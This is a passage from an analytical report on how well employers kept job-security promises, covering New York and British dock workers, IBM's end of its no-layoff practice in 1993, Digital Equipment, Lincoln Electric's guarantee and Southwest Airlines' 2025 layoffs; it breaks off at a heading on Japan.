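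New York's levy still depends on distance. PolicyRisk's *Shippers Rejoice* (2025) reports that the port cut the charge from $89 to $79 for most containers traveling within 260 miles, and a notice from the Federal Maritime Commission (2013) records an earlier reduction. A separate rate for nearby cargo makes sense if goods from farther inland can more easily switch ports. The levy pays for several benefits, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the $79.

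The guarantee lasted, but the employers gradually made it harder to collect. The New York Shipping Association's *Collective Bargaining Agreement for the Port of New York and New Jersey*, which ran from 2004 to 2010, stopped payments once a man's income from all sources reached 1,900 hours' pay. A joint board had to draft men on the guarantee into vacancies anywhere in the port. Men who were already ineligible remained ineligible for at least a year and could be hired only after those on the guarantee. The contract also required the board to make every effort to hold down and eventually reduce the levy that funded the guarantee.

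This pledge therefore counts as narrowed, but it lasted through four decades of container shipping, longer than the guarantee West Coast employers offered in 1960.

### The 50-mile container rules

Guaranteed pay did not keep work on the docks. Freight forwarders called consolidators used non-ILA workers to pack containers at inland depots. In 1969, after another long strike, the employers agreed to the Rules on Containers.

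The rules applied to containers that a shipping line owned or leased. If anyone other than the cargo owner's employees was going to pack or unpack one within 50 miles of the port, ILA members had to do the work at the pier. The 50-mile limit came from a formula for settling early grievances, "50 miles from Columbus Circle". A line that broke the rules paid $1,000 per container. Shipping lines also paid a royalty on containers that crossed the pier intact, as about 80 percent did.

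A 1973 supplement forbade the lines to supply containers to consolidators within the zone. When two consolidators, Dolphin and San Juan, kept packing containers there, the lines incurred about $47,000 in penalties and stopped supplying them. Both complained to the National Labor Relations Board.

Federal labor law forbids a union and an employer from agreeing that the employer will stop dealing with another company, but they may agree to preserve work that the union's members have traditionally done if the employer controls that work. The National Labor Relations Board ruled against the longshoremen's union because consolidators' employees, not longshoremen, had always packed containers away from the pier. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the board should have started with the work longshoremen did before containers, moving cargo piece by piece between truck and ship, and asked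 whether the union's container rules were a genuine attempt to preserve it.

The board then upheld most of the rules but refused to let the union apply them to truckers and warehouses that had handled cargo near the ports before containers existed. It reasoned that the container had eliminated the longshoremen's old work and left nothing to preserve. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning 6–3 in *NLRB v. Longshoremen* (1985). The majority pointed out that such agreements exist because a new technology makes work unnecessary. It also held that harm to outside companies did not make the rules unlawful under labor law.

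But the union had won on labor law alone. Shipping law forbids carriers to discriminate unfairly among their customers. Under the rules, a manufacturer could have its own staff pack a container, but a small shipper nearby could not have a consolidator do it. The Federal Maritime Commission ordered more than 140 carriers to stop applying the rules. It refused to weigh the benefit to longshoremen, because doing so would let carriers bargain away their legal duties to customers. An appeals court upheld the order in August 1988, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to a Department of Justice brief in *International Longshoremen's Association, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Maritime Commission, et al* (1988), the two sides had been able to enforce the rules consistently only since 1983.

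The employers' promise of container-packing work counts as abandoned, although they had defended it in court and a regulator ended it. As on the West Coast, their promise of money lasted longer than their promise of work.

### The 2024 strike

The ILA also dealt with unbound competitors by bringing them under contract. By 2004 one master contract covered container work along the whole East and Gulf coasts, so a shipping line could no longer escape its terms by moving from New York to Charleston.

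In October 2024 the union struck all of those ports for three days, in its first coastwide strike since 1977. It won a 62 percent wage increase over six years and went back to work with automation unresolved. S&P Global published an estimate that the raise would cost employers $4.95 billion through 2030 if hours kept growing by 4.3 percent a year. According to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), the two sides settled the remaining issues in January 2025, and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, which runs until September 30, 2030.

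Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes narrower protections than the "full protections against automation" that the union announced. The new contract keeps the previous one's ban on installing equipment "devoid of human interaction". Other new technology needs the union's agreement, and an arbitrator decides if the two sides cannot agree. Employers must also add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already running.

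A terminal can satisfy this wording and still need far fewer people. At Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes travel part of their path automatically, and one worker watching by video can handle several of them. The added jobs will be in maintenance. Virginia's port had 116 semi-automated cranes and planned 36 more, so the rule would require about 152 jobs. That is a real concession, but a conventional terminal would have one or more operators for every crane.

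The contract also restored the full container royalty on every ton. As trade grew, employers had capped the tonnage on which they paid in full and kept half of the royalties above the cap. Labor Notes expects the change to be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker in the busiest ports.

These terms have not yet been through a slump. The employers agreed to them after a shipping boom, when they faced a strike deadline and a union that President-elect Donald Trump publicly supported. They also still compete with West Coast ports, which are allowed to install fully automatic cranes.

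### Britain's dock labor scheme

Parliament put the British promise into law in 1947, when it created the National Dock Labour Scheme to end a system in which dockers gathered each morning and foremen picked the ones they wanted. In the ports it covered, only registered dockers could handle cargo, and only registered employers could hire them. Local boards, split equally between union and employer representatives, controlled the register and discipline, so an employer could not permanently dismiss a docker without the union's consent. Dockers who reported for work and found none received a minimum payment, which employers funded through a levy on wages.

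From 1967 every registered docker also had a permanent employer. If that employer closed, the docker went onto a "temporary unattached register" and lived on the minimum payment. The register grew as containers took work from the old docks, and the work of packing containers moved to inland depots with cheaper labor, as it had around New York. Dockers picketed the depots. In July 1972 a court jailed five of them for defying its orders, and a national dock strike began days after their release.

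Lord Aldington, chairman of the Port of London Authority, and Jack Jones, leader of the Transport and General Workers' Union, negotiated the settlement, which dockers called "jobs for life". It abolished the unattached register and ruled out compulsory redundancy. If an employer failed, the port's other employers had to take on its dockers. Men who chose to leave could receive up to £4,000.

The guarantee of jobs for life made each firm's failure more expensive for the firms that remained. Suppose five firms in a port employ 200 dockers each, and two of them close. The other three must now employ about 333 each, even if the closed firms' cargo has gone to another port. That raises their costs and makes another closure more likely.

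Much of the cargo went to ports outside the scheme. Felixstowe had been too small to include in 1947. It opened a container terminal in 1967 and was Britain's largest container port by the 1980s. Most of its dockers belonged to the same union, but its owners could decide how many men to employ. By 1989 ports outside the scheme handled roughly 30 percent of the country's trade.

A Labour government's 1976 bill would have let ministers extend the dock labour scheme to cargo work within five miles of the water. Parliament cut the distance to half a mile, and in 1978 the House of Commons rejected the order needed to put the new scheme into effect. The British union needed a parliamentary majority to extend the scheme, whereas the ILA could extend its guarantee to Baltimore by striking.

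The employers argued that the scheme made them pay for men they did not need while nearby rivals paid only for the men they used. They could not choose or discipline their own workforce, and they said the rules discouraged investment in the old ports. The union replied that casual hiring would return without the scheme. It could also point out that the scheme had not frozen employment, since the register had shrunk from about 80,000 men in the late 1940s to about 9,400 in 1989, almost entirely through retirement and paid departures.

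Margaret Thatcher's government announced in April 1989 that it would abolish the scheme, and the law passed that July. The union struck for about three weeks and lost, while Felixstowe and most other ports outside the scheme kept working. Registered dockers who lost their jobs could claim up to £35,000, an offer that expired after three years. By then, more than 7,000 of the 9,400 registered dockers had left. By the standard applied to Pacific Bell, this pledge was replaced, because severance pay, available for a limited time, took the place of a guaranteed job.

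The scheme lasted 42 years, but it is little evidence of whether employers keep their word, because employers had no legal way out. The scheme was also not the only reason Felixstowe grew. The port is close to Rotterdam, and Britain's trade was shifting toward Europe, which would have hurt Liverpool under any labor rules. The British case is better evidence about enforcement. The law protected dockers through the arrival of containers, which would have given many employers reason to break a voluntary promise. But it bound only some ports, which gave their owners a strong reason to campaign for its repeal. The rush of departures after 1989 suggests that the law had preserved many of the remaining jobs, though some men surely left because £35,000 was a good offer.

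## IBM's no-layoff practice and its end in 1993

IBM avoided layoffs for about half a century, though no law or union contract required it to. It called this practice "full employment" and abandoned it in 1993. Unlike Britain's port employers, IBM could have ended the practice at any time, so its record is a better test of whether a company will keep a promise without being forced to.

### A practice, not a guarantee

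Thomas Watson Sr., who ran IBM from 1914, took the idea of job security from his former employer, the National Cash Register Company (NCR). According to *The Emergence and Evolution of IBM's "Grand Bargain," 1933-1971*, NCR's chief executive, John Patterson, used to say that good wages and secure jobs paid for themselves because workers took more care, stayed long enough to repay the cost of training them, and did not join unions. In the early 1930s, Watson kept workers he did not need and stockpiled what they made, as The American Prospect recounts. This proved profitable when the federal government needed machines to run Social Security.

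IBM was careful about what it put in writing. In a 1958 message collected in IBM's *Thirty Years of Management Briefings* (1988), chief executive Thomas Watson Jr. told managers to make no commitment unless they were "dead certain" of keeping it. In the statement of principles he reissued in 1969, Watson promised pay on merit and a fair hearing for complaints, but did not mention job security. In the early 1990s Dick Hallock, IBM's director of employee relations and planning, said that full employment was "not a guarantee, but rather a function of our prosperity". This condition was as broad as any escape clause Nix found in union contracts.

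The practice also never covered people whose work IBM judged poor. Employees could appeal a dismissal as far as the chairman's office, but no neutral outsider decided the case. On the West Coast docks, by contrast, an arbitrator could settle what a promise meant.

### How IBM avoided layoffs

When work ran short in one place, IBM moved the work or the workers. Employees joked that the company's initials stood for "I've Been Moved", according to Marketplace's *IBM*. IBM's briefings from the mid-1970s describe how this worked. In the first half of 1975, revenue rose 8 percent from a year earlier, but costs rose 12 percent and profit fell. IBM shifted work among almost all of its plants and transferred more than 2,000 volunteers. It retrained many others, a quarter of them for new careers, and paid nearly 2,000 long-serving American employees to leave. It also hired few people for almost three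 years. In August 1976 the chief executive, Frank Cary, told managers that they had preserved full employment while reducing the workforce.

Galagan reports in *IBM Gets Its Arms Around Education* that by the 1980s IBM was spending $900 million a year on education, and its employees averaged about 12 days of it a year. Much of this was ordinary job training, but some replaced layoffs. When IBM automated its typewriter plant in Lexington, Kentucky, it retrained hundreds of assemblers in electronics, robotics and computers. In March 1991 it sold the typewriter business, which took those jobs off its payroll without a layoff.

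Executives believed that the practice made IBM's employees loyal and more willing than workers elsewhere to accept new assignments. This was very useful to a company whose products kept changing, for much the same reason that Toyota benefits when workers do not fear that their suggestions will eliminate their jobs.

IBM could also afford its no-layoff practice. Its near-monopoly in mainframes, the large central computers that big organizations used for data processing, supplied two-thirds of its profits. The earlier downturns had been short. In July 1971 Vincent Learson, then chief executive, assured managers that IBM's difficulties were temporary, though he did not know when they would end. He was right. A company that has been right about this several times will probably expect the next slump to be temporary too.

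### The buyouts

The slump of the late 1980s continued. Personal computers and other small machines could do many of a mainframe's tasks at much lower cost, and the yearly growth of IBM's mainframe revenue fell from 15 percent in the 1970s to 7 percent. IBM still earned $6.02 billion on revenue of $69 billion in 1990 (IBM, 2001). The next year it reported a loss of $2.8 billion, its first annual loss, according to *Red Ink Reflects Recession and Restructuring* (Potts, 1992).

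By then IBM had been shrinking for several years. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Will Slash 25,000 Jobs in Restructuring* (1992) gives a peak of 406,000 employees in 1986, though other accounts date the peak to 1985. IBM then cut about 100,000 jobs through voluntary departures, most of them in 1991 and 1992.

| End of year | Employees | Average yearly fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 405,500 | |
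| 1988 | 389,300 | 5,400 |
| 1990 | 373,816 | 7,700 |
| 1992 | 307,000 | 33,400 |
| 1993 (forecast that July) | 250,000 | 57,000 |

The figures for 1985 and 1988 come from a management textbook published by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2015).

At first the buyouts were consistent with the promise. In October 1986 John Akers, the chief executive, offered early retirement on generous terms and told managers that the choice was "completely voluntary". He wrote that nobody should feel pressure to leave and that managers should treat those who stayed no differently from before.

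In May 1991, still under Akers, IBM let managers choose which employees to push out (Carroll 1991, *IBM Wants Its Managers to Encourage Certain Workers to Leave the Company*). It offered those employees two weeks' pay for each year of service, but only one week's if they stayed and left later. Managers were told to warn marginal employees who wanted to stay that they might face pay cuts or eventual dismissal. IBM was also firing more people for poor performance, which it called "management-initiated attrition".

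IBM made the change because a buyout open to everyone appeals most to people who can easily find another job, and managers had complained about losing too many of their best employees. A spokesman said that the no-layoff tradition continued because the program would force nobody to leave. Many employees felt that it came very close to layoffs. That year Akers said that by December IBM would have almost 50,000 fewer employees than five years earlier, "all without compromising our full employment practice", as Tech Monitor reported.

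His claim was literally true, since IBM had still announced no layoffs. But by May 1991, IBM had narrowed the practice by threatening people who refused a buyout. It didn't admit the practice was over until almost two years later. The instructions to managers and the falling severance terms showed the change clearly, but an outsider who watched only for a formal announcement would have missed it.

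### From warnings to layoffs

IBM prepared its staff in stages for the end of its no-layoff practice. In its annual report in early 1992, it wrote that if it needed further large cuts, "we will reassess full employment and do what is best for IBM". The same report assured shareholders that IBM saw no need to cut the dividend, but within about a year it had cut the yearly dividend from $4.84 a share to $2.16.

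In December 1992, IBM announced 25,000 more job cuts and conceded that it would probably have to abandon the no-layoff policy. The first forced layoffs, in February 1993, were small. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM to Begin Forced Layoffs* reported that IBM wanted to cut 500 jobs at its headquarters in Armonk, New York, and could not find enough volunteers.

On March 30, IBM declared 7,700 people "surplus" at its mainframe and chip plants in New York's Hudson Valley. It dismissed about 3,000 outright and gave the others, who were close to qualifying for a pension, a few weeks to consider a retirement package. Local officials had asked gun shops to close for the day. One of those dismissed, Michael Cunningham, had worked there for 16 years and earned about $35,000 a year. Severance was capped at 26 weeks' pay, so he would have received about $17,500, plus a year's health insurance and a $2,500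 retraining grant.

*IBM Is Planning $2 Billion Charge To Slash Jobs* (Miller, 1993) reports that by July, IBM expected about 50,000 people to leave during 1993, twice its earlier forecast. The executives who ended full employment had spent years defending it, though popular accounts often attribute its end to Louis Gerstner, the outsider who replaced Akers. Gerstner arrived in April, after the headquarters layoffs and the Hudson Valley dismissals, and Miller notes that the year's program was already under way. Gerstner continued the cuts and was widely expected to add to them.

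The practice counts as abandoned because IBM's severance terms were not a new promise to the employees who remained. IBM had offered similar terms for years, and it warned American employees that their benefits would shrink drastically if they left after June 30. By contrast, Pacific Bell's managers got a new policy in place of the old one, and British dockers got compensation that Parliament had written into law.

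A no-layoff promise is self-enforcing only if keeping it is worth at least what it costs the employer, and IBM's had become expensive to keep. In a worked example for Galagan's article, IBM's managers put an employee's pay and benefits at $50,000 a year. If IBM permanently no longer needed 50,000 of its employees, keeping them would have cost $2.5 billion a year. To justify that, the trust of the remaining 250,000 would have had to be worth at least $10,000 a year per employee, a fifth of each one's pay and benefits.

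That trust was still valuable to IBM. A former communications manager told Marketplace that productivity fell as people looked for other jobs and speculated about who would be laid off next. *Death of the 'Grand Bargain'*, a paper by a former IBM employee, argues that the layoffs changed the company's culture more than anything else did, and reports that historians and employees generally think this change hurt IBM's performance. But laying people off was probably becoming less damaging to a company's reputation, since permanent layoffs were becoming more common at large American companies.

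### Did the practice cause the crisis?

One explanation is that its no-layoff practice made IBM slow and bloated, so that it fell further than it needed to. The American Prospect collected examples from the Hudson Valley. Quality staff investigated for weeks after a customer received one bolt without threads from a batch of perhaps 100,000. Jack Toulan, a former manager, recalled people who did little real work but were very hard to fire. He also described meetings at which 20 or 30 people discussed 30 problems and solved none.

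IBM's chief executives had complained about the same bureaucracy when the company was thriving. In January 1972 Learson wrote of the "army of sign-offs" that a new product needed, and of a site where any important subject brought 30 people to a meeting. In 1981 John Opel, a later chief executive, learned that a development group had waited eight weeks and collected 31 signatures to buy a small piece of equipment. IBM made large profits for two decades despite these habits, so they alone cannot explain why it started losing money in 1991.

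Revenue per employee also doesn't clearly show that IBM had too many people. In 1990 it was about $185,000 at IBM and about $141,000 at Hewlett-Packard, another large computer maker. The comparison is rough, because IBM's dominance let it charge high prices for mainframes, which can keep revenue per employee high even when many staff are idle.

The rival explanation is that IBM's executives chose the wrong strategy, and the company ended the practice when it lost the profits that had paid for it. IBM invented nearly all the core technology in computer disk drives, but it concentrated on large drives for mainframes and let Seagate and Conner take the market for smaller ones. It led early in personal computers but lost the most valuable parts of that business to partners such as Microsoft. A harsher employment policy would not have reversed these decisions.

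Still, the practice probably did make the crisis more expensive. If IBM had made the 67,000 job cuts of 1991 and 1992 two years earlier, it would have saved about $3.3 billion a year, or nearly 5 percent of its 1990 revenue, assuming $50,000 per person. This estimate is high because it treats those employees' work as worth nothing. Buyouts were also expensive. Miller reported that each departure in 1993 cost IBM roughly $100,000 on average. Severance for 29,000 employees who left voluntarily accounted for part of the company's 1991 loss.

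But the no-layoff promise did not prevent IBM from shrinking quickly. Using mostly voluntary methods, it cut four times as many jobs a year in 1991 and 1992 as in the two years before. It could have done this earlier, and probably didn't because its executives saw no emergency while the company was earning $6 billion a year. The evidence therefore suggests that bad strategy was the main cause of IBM's decline, though the no-layoff practice added to its costs. We can't tell from this evidence whether decades of job security made executives complacent, because the mainframe profits that paid for that security could have done so on their own.

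### Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment, the second-largest American computer maker, offers a partial check on these explanations. Like IBM, it had never had a layoff. It mainly sold minicomputers, which were smaller than mainframes but also used the manufacturer's own designs. Cheap new chips and standard software undercut both. *Down Time*, an article about Digital's slowdown, reports that by the end of the 1980s the same change had forced three other minicomputer makers, Prime, Data General and Wang, to lay off workers.

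Digital also tried buyouts first, but had much less money for them. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a $550 million charge for voluntary severance helped reduce Digital's profit from $1.07 billion to $74.4 million in the year to June 1990, and that the company had its first quarterly loss. About 3,700 people took the offer. In January 1991 Digital announced that it would lay off another 3,500, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3,500 to Lose Jobs in Digital’s First Layoffs*. Digital had about the same revenue as Hewlett-Packard but employed 123,000 people to Hewlett-Packard's 92,000, so the case that Digital was overstaffed is stronger than the case that IBM was.

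The industry thus seems to explain why both companies laid people off, and their different finances help explain the timing. Digital announced its first layoffs about six months after the end of its first loss-making quarter. IBM began layoffs two years after Digital, about 13 months after reporting its first annual loss. Profits from mainframes had delayed layoffs at IBM, much as Hallock's remark about prosperity implied. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, kept its no-layoff guarantee through the same years, but it did not face a technology that made its main product obsolete.

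Digital gave up job security sooner than IBM, but this did not help it enough, which suggests that job security was not the main problem at these companies. Digital's founder, Ken Olsen, lost his post in 1992, and his successor, Robert Palmer, cut jobs much faster, with 6,500 layoffs in a single quarter, the Los Angeles Times' *Digital Layoffs to Decline* (1993) reported. The workforce fell from 137,000 in 1989 to 85,000, and Palmer then told staff that revenue justified 65,000 or fewer, according to Black, in *Digital plans up to 20,000 job cuts*. Digital ceased to exist as a separate company in 1998, while IBM, which had kept its promise for longer, survived.

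## Lincoln Electric and Southwest Airlines

IBM and Digital dropped their no-layoff practices after they lost the profits that had paid for them. Lincoln Electric and Southwest Airlines kept theirs through severe slumps. Lincoln, which makes welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, has had a formal job guarantee since 1958 and has never laid off a covered worker for lack of business. Southwest had no mass layoffs from its first flight in 1971 until February 2025, when it cut 1,750 jobs just after a year of record revenue. The cuts came only after an outside investor had won seats on its board.

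### What Lincoln guarantees

James Lincoln, who led Lincoln Electric for about 50 years, thought that factory workers held back because they feared some of them would lose their jobs if output rose. He tried out a job guarantee in 1951 and made it company policy in 1958, as Colvin recounts in *A $12 billion manufacturing powerhouse has avoided layoffs for 70 years* (2023). The idea came from the workers' representatives on an advisory board, according to a University of Alberta profile of the company.

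The original rule guaranteed anyone with more than two years' service at least 30 hours' work a week, 49 weeks a year, as Sharplin described in *Human Resource Planning* (1985). According to Lincoln Electric's *2025 Annual Report & 2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the current plan covers substantially all employees of the Cleveland-area operations and guarantees them work for at least 75 percent of the standard week. That week is now 40 hours, so the minimum is still 30. Lincoln Electric tells job applicants that employees qualify after three years. In return, employees must accept shorter hours or a transfer when orders are low and overtime when orders are high.

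Lincoln can get out of its guarantee in two ways. The guarantee lapses when events beyond the company's control seriously restrict its normal operations, and Lincoln has no union to dispute its reading of that clause. The company can also end the whole plan without a reason at the end of any calendar year, with at least six months' notice, so a notice given in July would leave the guarantee in force for almost 18 months. Pacific Bell gave its managers about six months' notice, so Lincoln's guarantee is roughly as easy to withdraw as theirs was. Frank Koller, who wrote a book about the plan, told Marketplace (2010) that it was "definitely not a job for life" but a bargain.

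The guarantee also excludes poor performers. Time's *Lincoln Electric*, written during an earlier downturn, said workers would keep their jobs however low their company ratings were. But in 2009 Lincoln listed "those not meeting performance standards" among the people its policy did not cover. IBM's practice had the same exception, and IBM used it more as its business declined.

### How pay falls instead of jobs

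Since 1914 Lincoln has paid most of its Cleveland factory workers by the piece. It can lower the rate for a job only if the method changes, for instance when it installs a faster machine. Workers also receive a year-end bonus, often equal to half their base pay. Executives set the total, and supervisors' twice-yearly ratings determine each worker's share. The ratings must average 100, so a supervisor who gives one person 110 has to give someone else less than 100.

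In 2022, an excellent year, the average worker earned $55,970 in base pay and a bonus of about $37,500, or $93,470 in all. Suppose a factory employs 100 such workers for 40 hours a week and its orders fall by a quarter. Laying off 25 of them would save about $1.4 million a year in base pay. Cutting everyone to 30 hours would save the same amount, because each worker would lose a quarter of their base pay.

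If the bonus also halves, each worker earns about $60,700, and the factory's payroll falls by 35 percent without a layoff. An employer that paid the same $93,470 as a fixed salary would have to dismiss 35 of its 100 workers to save as much.

Lincoln's promise is self-enforcing mainly because its system leaves the company little to gain by breaking it. When shorter hours save as much in wages as layoffs would, a layoff saves little extra beyond the cost of benefits such as health insurance, so even modest trust is enough to sustain the promise.

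But hours can fall only so far. If the factory's orders fell by 40 percent, it would need the hours of 60 full-time workers but have to pay for the hours of 75, spending about $840,000 a year on work it did not need. Overtime gives Lincoln more room to cut hours. According to strategy+business' *The Enduring Management Wisdom of Lincoln*, people there typically work as many as 55 hours a week, and from that level the company can cut hours by 45 percent before it reaches the minimum. Long weeks in good years also let Lincoln hire fewer people whom it would later have to keep.

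The workers bear much of the risk. Someone who worked 30 hours a week at 2022 rates and received no bonus would earn about $42,000, less than half that year's average. Colvin found employees complaining online about unpredictable hours and supervisors who played favorites. Lincoln Electric says in its *Form 10-K* for 2024 that it deliberately sets base pay below the market rate and aims to more than make up the difference with incentives. In 2024, its sales fell by 4 percent, its net income by 15 percent, and the cost of its discretionary bonuses across the company by 13 percent.

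### Lincoln's slumps

The guarantee's hardest test came in the early 1980s. Sales fell by 40 percent in 18 months, according to *Creative Management Transforms People into Profits*, a first-person account from inside the company published in In Business Magazine. Lincoln cut its factory week from 54 hours to 30 and still had excess capacity. It faced pressure to lay off everyone with less than two years' experience, whom the guarantee did not cover.

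Lincoln laid off nobody it had promised to keep, but in the 1982 recession it raised the qualifying period for the promise from two years to three, according to the University of Alberta profile. The pledge therefore counts as narrowed under the four outcomes. Popular accounts of Lincoln's unbroken record tend to leave this out. The change was small, and Lincoln has kept the terms since then.

The next threat came from Lincoln's expansion abroad in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which was meant to counter foreign competition and slowing growth at home. *Lincoln Electric Company in the 1990s* (Roberts, 1997) calls the results "not entirely satisfactory". Losses abroad made the whole company unprofitable in 1992 and 1993. Even so, 2,675 workers shared $55 million in bonuses in 1993, according to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History. That was about $20,553 each, compared with $22,008 each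 for 2,684 workers in 1981. The number of recipients had hardly changed, but the average bonus had fallen by about two-fifths after inflation.

Writers often describe the bonus as a fixed share of profits, and strategy+business puts that share at a third. The 1993 payment doesn't fit that description unless Lincoln counted only its American profits. Executives could have cut the bonus much further, but they may have judged that Cleveland's workers would feel cheated if they lost it because of acquisitions they had no part in, and would trust the rest of the bargain less.

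Lincoln again cut its workweek to 30 hours in the recession of 2008–09. It had paid its highest bonuses ever in 2008, more than $28,000 per employee, according to PBS's *Lincoln Electric*. The Fabricator's *Lincoln Electric announces cost-saving measures* (2009) reports that in February 2009 the company canceled merit raises, suspended its contributions to retirement accounts and offered buyouts to all of its roughly 2,900 bonus-eligible employees in Cleveland. Executives expected to lose as much as 45 percent of their pay.

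The chief executive, John Stropki, later told PBS NewsHour's *Cleveland Company Welds Job Security With Profits* that Lincoln "didn't lay off any of our employees" in the recession. At most, that is true of the employees the guarantee covered. Lincoln was cutting temporary workers, dismissing people it rated as poor performers and reviewing the jobs of those with less than three years' service, and it expected to shrink its worldwide workforce by more than 10 percent. Workers without a guarantee lost work first, as they did on the West Coast docks.

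Lincoln could also afford to wait for demand to recover, because it began 2009 with more than $275 million in cash and no net debt. Lincoln Electric (2010) told shareholders that it moved some factory staff into product development and brought out 108 new products in nine months. IBM had also retrained and reassigned people, but demand for mainframes never recovered the way demand for welding equipment did.

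The pandemic slump of 2020 was much shorter. Lincoln cut hours, moved people to busier departments and offered a few weeks of voluntary unpaid leave. Total employment fell by less than 3 percent, mostly through attrition and buyouts, and recovered the next year. Demand returned sooner than expected, and the company says it could deliver when competitors could not. A no-layoff policy makes the most sense when an employer expects a slump to be short, because keeping workers avoids the cost of hiring and training people again, and the promise may then cost nothing.

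### Plants outside Cleveland

The guarantee has never covered Lincoln's foreign plants, and the company has grown mostly outside Cleveland. In the mid-1980s Lincoln employed nearly 3,000 people, most of them in two factories near the city. It still has roughly 3,000 factory workers there, but it now employs about 12,000 people worldwide. So the guarantee covers about as many people as 40 years ago, but a much smaller share of Lincoln's workforce.

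Christopher Mapes, Lincoln's chief executive in 2023, told Colvin that he would extend the whole system to every plant if he could. Local law is one obstacle. The Netherlands restricts performance pay, and Venezuela does not allow piecework or discretionary bonuses. Lincoln could still promise not to lay people off under either rule, but keeping the promise would cost much more without flexible pay.

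Lincoln has cut jobs freely in these places. It closed two European plants in 2009 and laid off workers after buying the French company Air Liquide's welding business in 2017. The company doesn't count cuts after an acquisition as layoffs, because in its view the previous owner had hired too many people. Lincoln grows by buying other companies, so this definition helps it cut jobs without reporting them as layoffs.

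The wording of Lincoln's Cleveland guarantee was the same at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, although the company's sales volume fell about 4 percent during the year. Its Americas welding business recorded restructuring charges of $18.8 million in 2024 and $9.8 million in 2025 for plans that reduced headcount and merged factories. That business includes plants throughout North and South America, so the charges are not evidence that Cleveland lost jobs. Lincoln has warned that further restructuring is possible.

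### Southwest's first layoffs

Southwest never had a written guarantee like Lincoln's, but no other major American airline could match its record of avoiding mass layoffs, as the industry critic William McGee noted in a post quoted in The HR Digest's *What Led to Southwest Airlines' First Mass Layoffs in 53 Years*. When passengers stayed away after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, other airlines laid off many employees. Southwest avoided forced job cuts with the help of employees who voluntarily gave back part of their salaries, according to McGraw Hill's *Southwest Airlines Lays Off Employees for the First Time* (2025). Southwest's workers did this once, whereas Lincoln's pay system reduces pay automatically in every slump.

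Southwest came close to breaking its no-furlough record during the pandemic. In December 2020 it warned nearly 7,000 employees that it might furlough them, then withdrew the warnings after Congress extended payroll aid to airlines. This episode is weaker evidence of the company's commitment because taxpayers covered much of the cost of keeping the staff.

In 2024 Elliott Investment Management bought a large stake in Southwest, whose share price had fallen sharply since early 2021. Elliott pressed the airline to raise profits and wanted to replace its chief executive, Bob Jordan. A settlement that autumn gave Elliott several board seats and left Jordan in his post. The layoffs followed within months, according to Recruiting News Network's *Southwest Airlines to Cut 15 Percent of Corporate Staff in Mass Layoff*.

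On February 17, 2025, Southwest announced it would cut 1,750 jobs, or 15 percent of its corporate workforce (Veiga 2025, *Southwest Airlines prepares its first sweeping layoffs ever*). Eleven were senior leadership posts. Jordan told employees that the company's "leadership and noncontract functions" had grown too fast (Bloomberg 2025, *Southwest to Cut 15% of Corporate Jobs in First-Ever Layoffs*). Southwest spared its pilots and flight attendants, who have union contracts.

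International Business Times' *Southwest Airlines To Cut 1,750 Jobs In First-Ever Mass Layoffs* reports that Southwest expected to save $210 million in 2025 and $300 million in 2026, for a one-time cost of $60 million to $80 million. At the 2026 rate, the layoffs would save about $171,000 a year per job and recover their one-time cost in roughly three months.

About 9,900 corporate employees remained. Keeping everyone would have been better for Southwest only if the trust of those who remained was worth about $30,000 a year per person, three times the figure for IBM in 1993. This estimate is too high, because it treats the lost jobs as useless and assumes that the layoffs did not reduce flight crews' trust in the airline. Ascott wrote in *Southwest's First Layoff In 54 Years Shatters Loyalty* (2025) that the announcement had crippled the airline's employee-first culture, but that was only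 three days after the event, too early for anyone to know.

Southwest's no-layoff practice counts as abandoned, though one could call it narrowed because flight crews kept their jobs. It rested only on an unbroken record of avoiding layoffs, and after the layoffs of February 2025 no employee could rely on that record.

### Falling demand and changing control

In 2025 Southwest had just reported record revenue, as Shibu points out in *‘Unprecedented in Our 53-Year History’* (2025), and faced no fall in demand, though its labor costs were rising and its profits lagged. When air travel fell sharply in 2001, the airline laid off nobody.

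Spreading a pay cut across employees works when demand falls because they can expect their pay to recover with sales. Investors who think a company has too many managers want a permanent saving, so a temporary pay cut would not have satisfied Elliott. Employees would also have had little reason to offer one while revenue was at a record high.

A change in control also affects how much a company values its employees' trust. Managers who have spent decades building that trust may see layoffs as a waste of it. New directors may doubt that it is worth much, or may want results sooner than it can produce them. They can then decide that a promise is not worth keeping, even if the market has not changed. Economists have studied this possibility in hostile takeovers.

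McGee blamed Elliott for the job losses. The timing supports him, but Jordan's explanation could also be true. If the corporate staff had grown too fast, Southwest could have saved money by cutting it before Elliott arrived, yet its leaders had chosen not to. Elliott's pressure therefore probably explains why the layoffs came when they did, even if rising costs would eventually have led to them.

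Lincoln's guarantee has not been through a comparable change. Flexible pay would make the guarantee cheap to keep in a slump under any owner, but a board that wanted to permanently reduce the Cleveland workforce could end it with six months' notice.

### Are these just the survivors?

Books and business school cases cover companies that kept their promises and leave out those that quietly dropped them. As late as 2024, a list of employers that had never had a mass layoff would have included Southwest.

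Some guarantee plans would last for decades by luck alone. If each of the 200 or so American plans of the early 1950s had a 95 percent chance of lasting any given year, whatever its design, five or six would still be in force 70 years later. Writers would then try to explain why each one had lasted.

Harvard Business School published its first case on Lincoln in 1948, three years before the trial guarantee began, so it did not originally choose the company because the guarantee had lasted. Lincoln was already famous for its bonuses and productivity. Because the company was exceptionally successful before it guaranteed jobs, its profits may have sustained the guarantee more than they resulted from it.

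The ideal test would compare Lincoln with other companies that combined a job guarantee with flexible pay, including any that failed. Lincoln told Colvin that it knew of no company that had adopted its full system, so the closest available comparison is between Lincoln's own plants. During the 2009 recession, the same managers cut hours in Cleveland but closed plants in Europe. That fits the view that flexible pay saves jobs, though Cleveland was also the company's headquarters and might have been the last place to lose its factories under any pay system.

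## Lifetime employment in Japan

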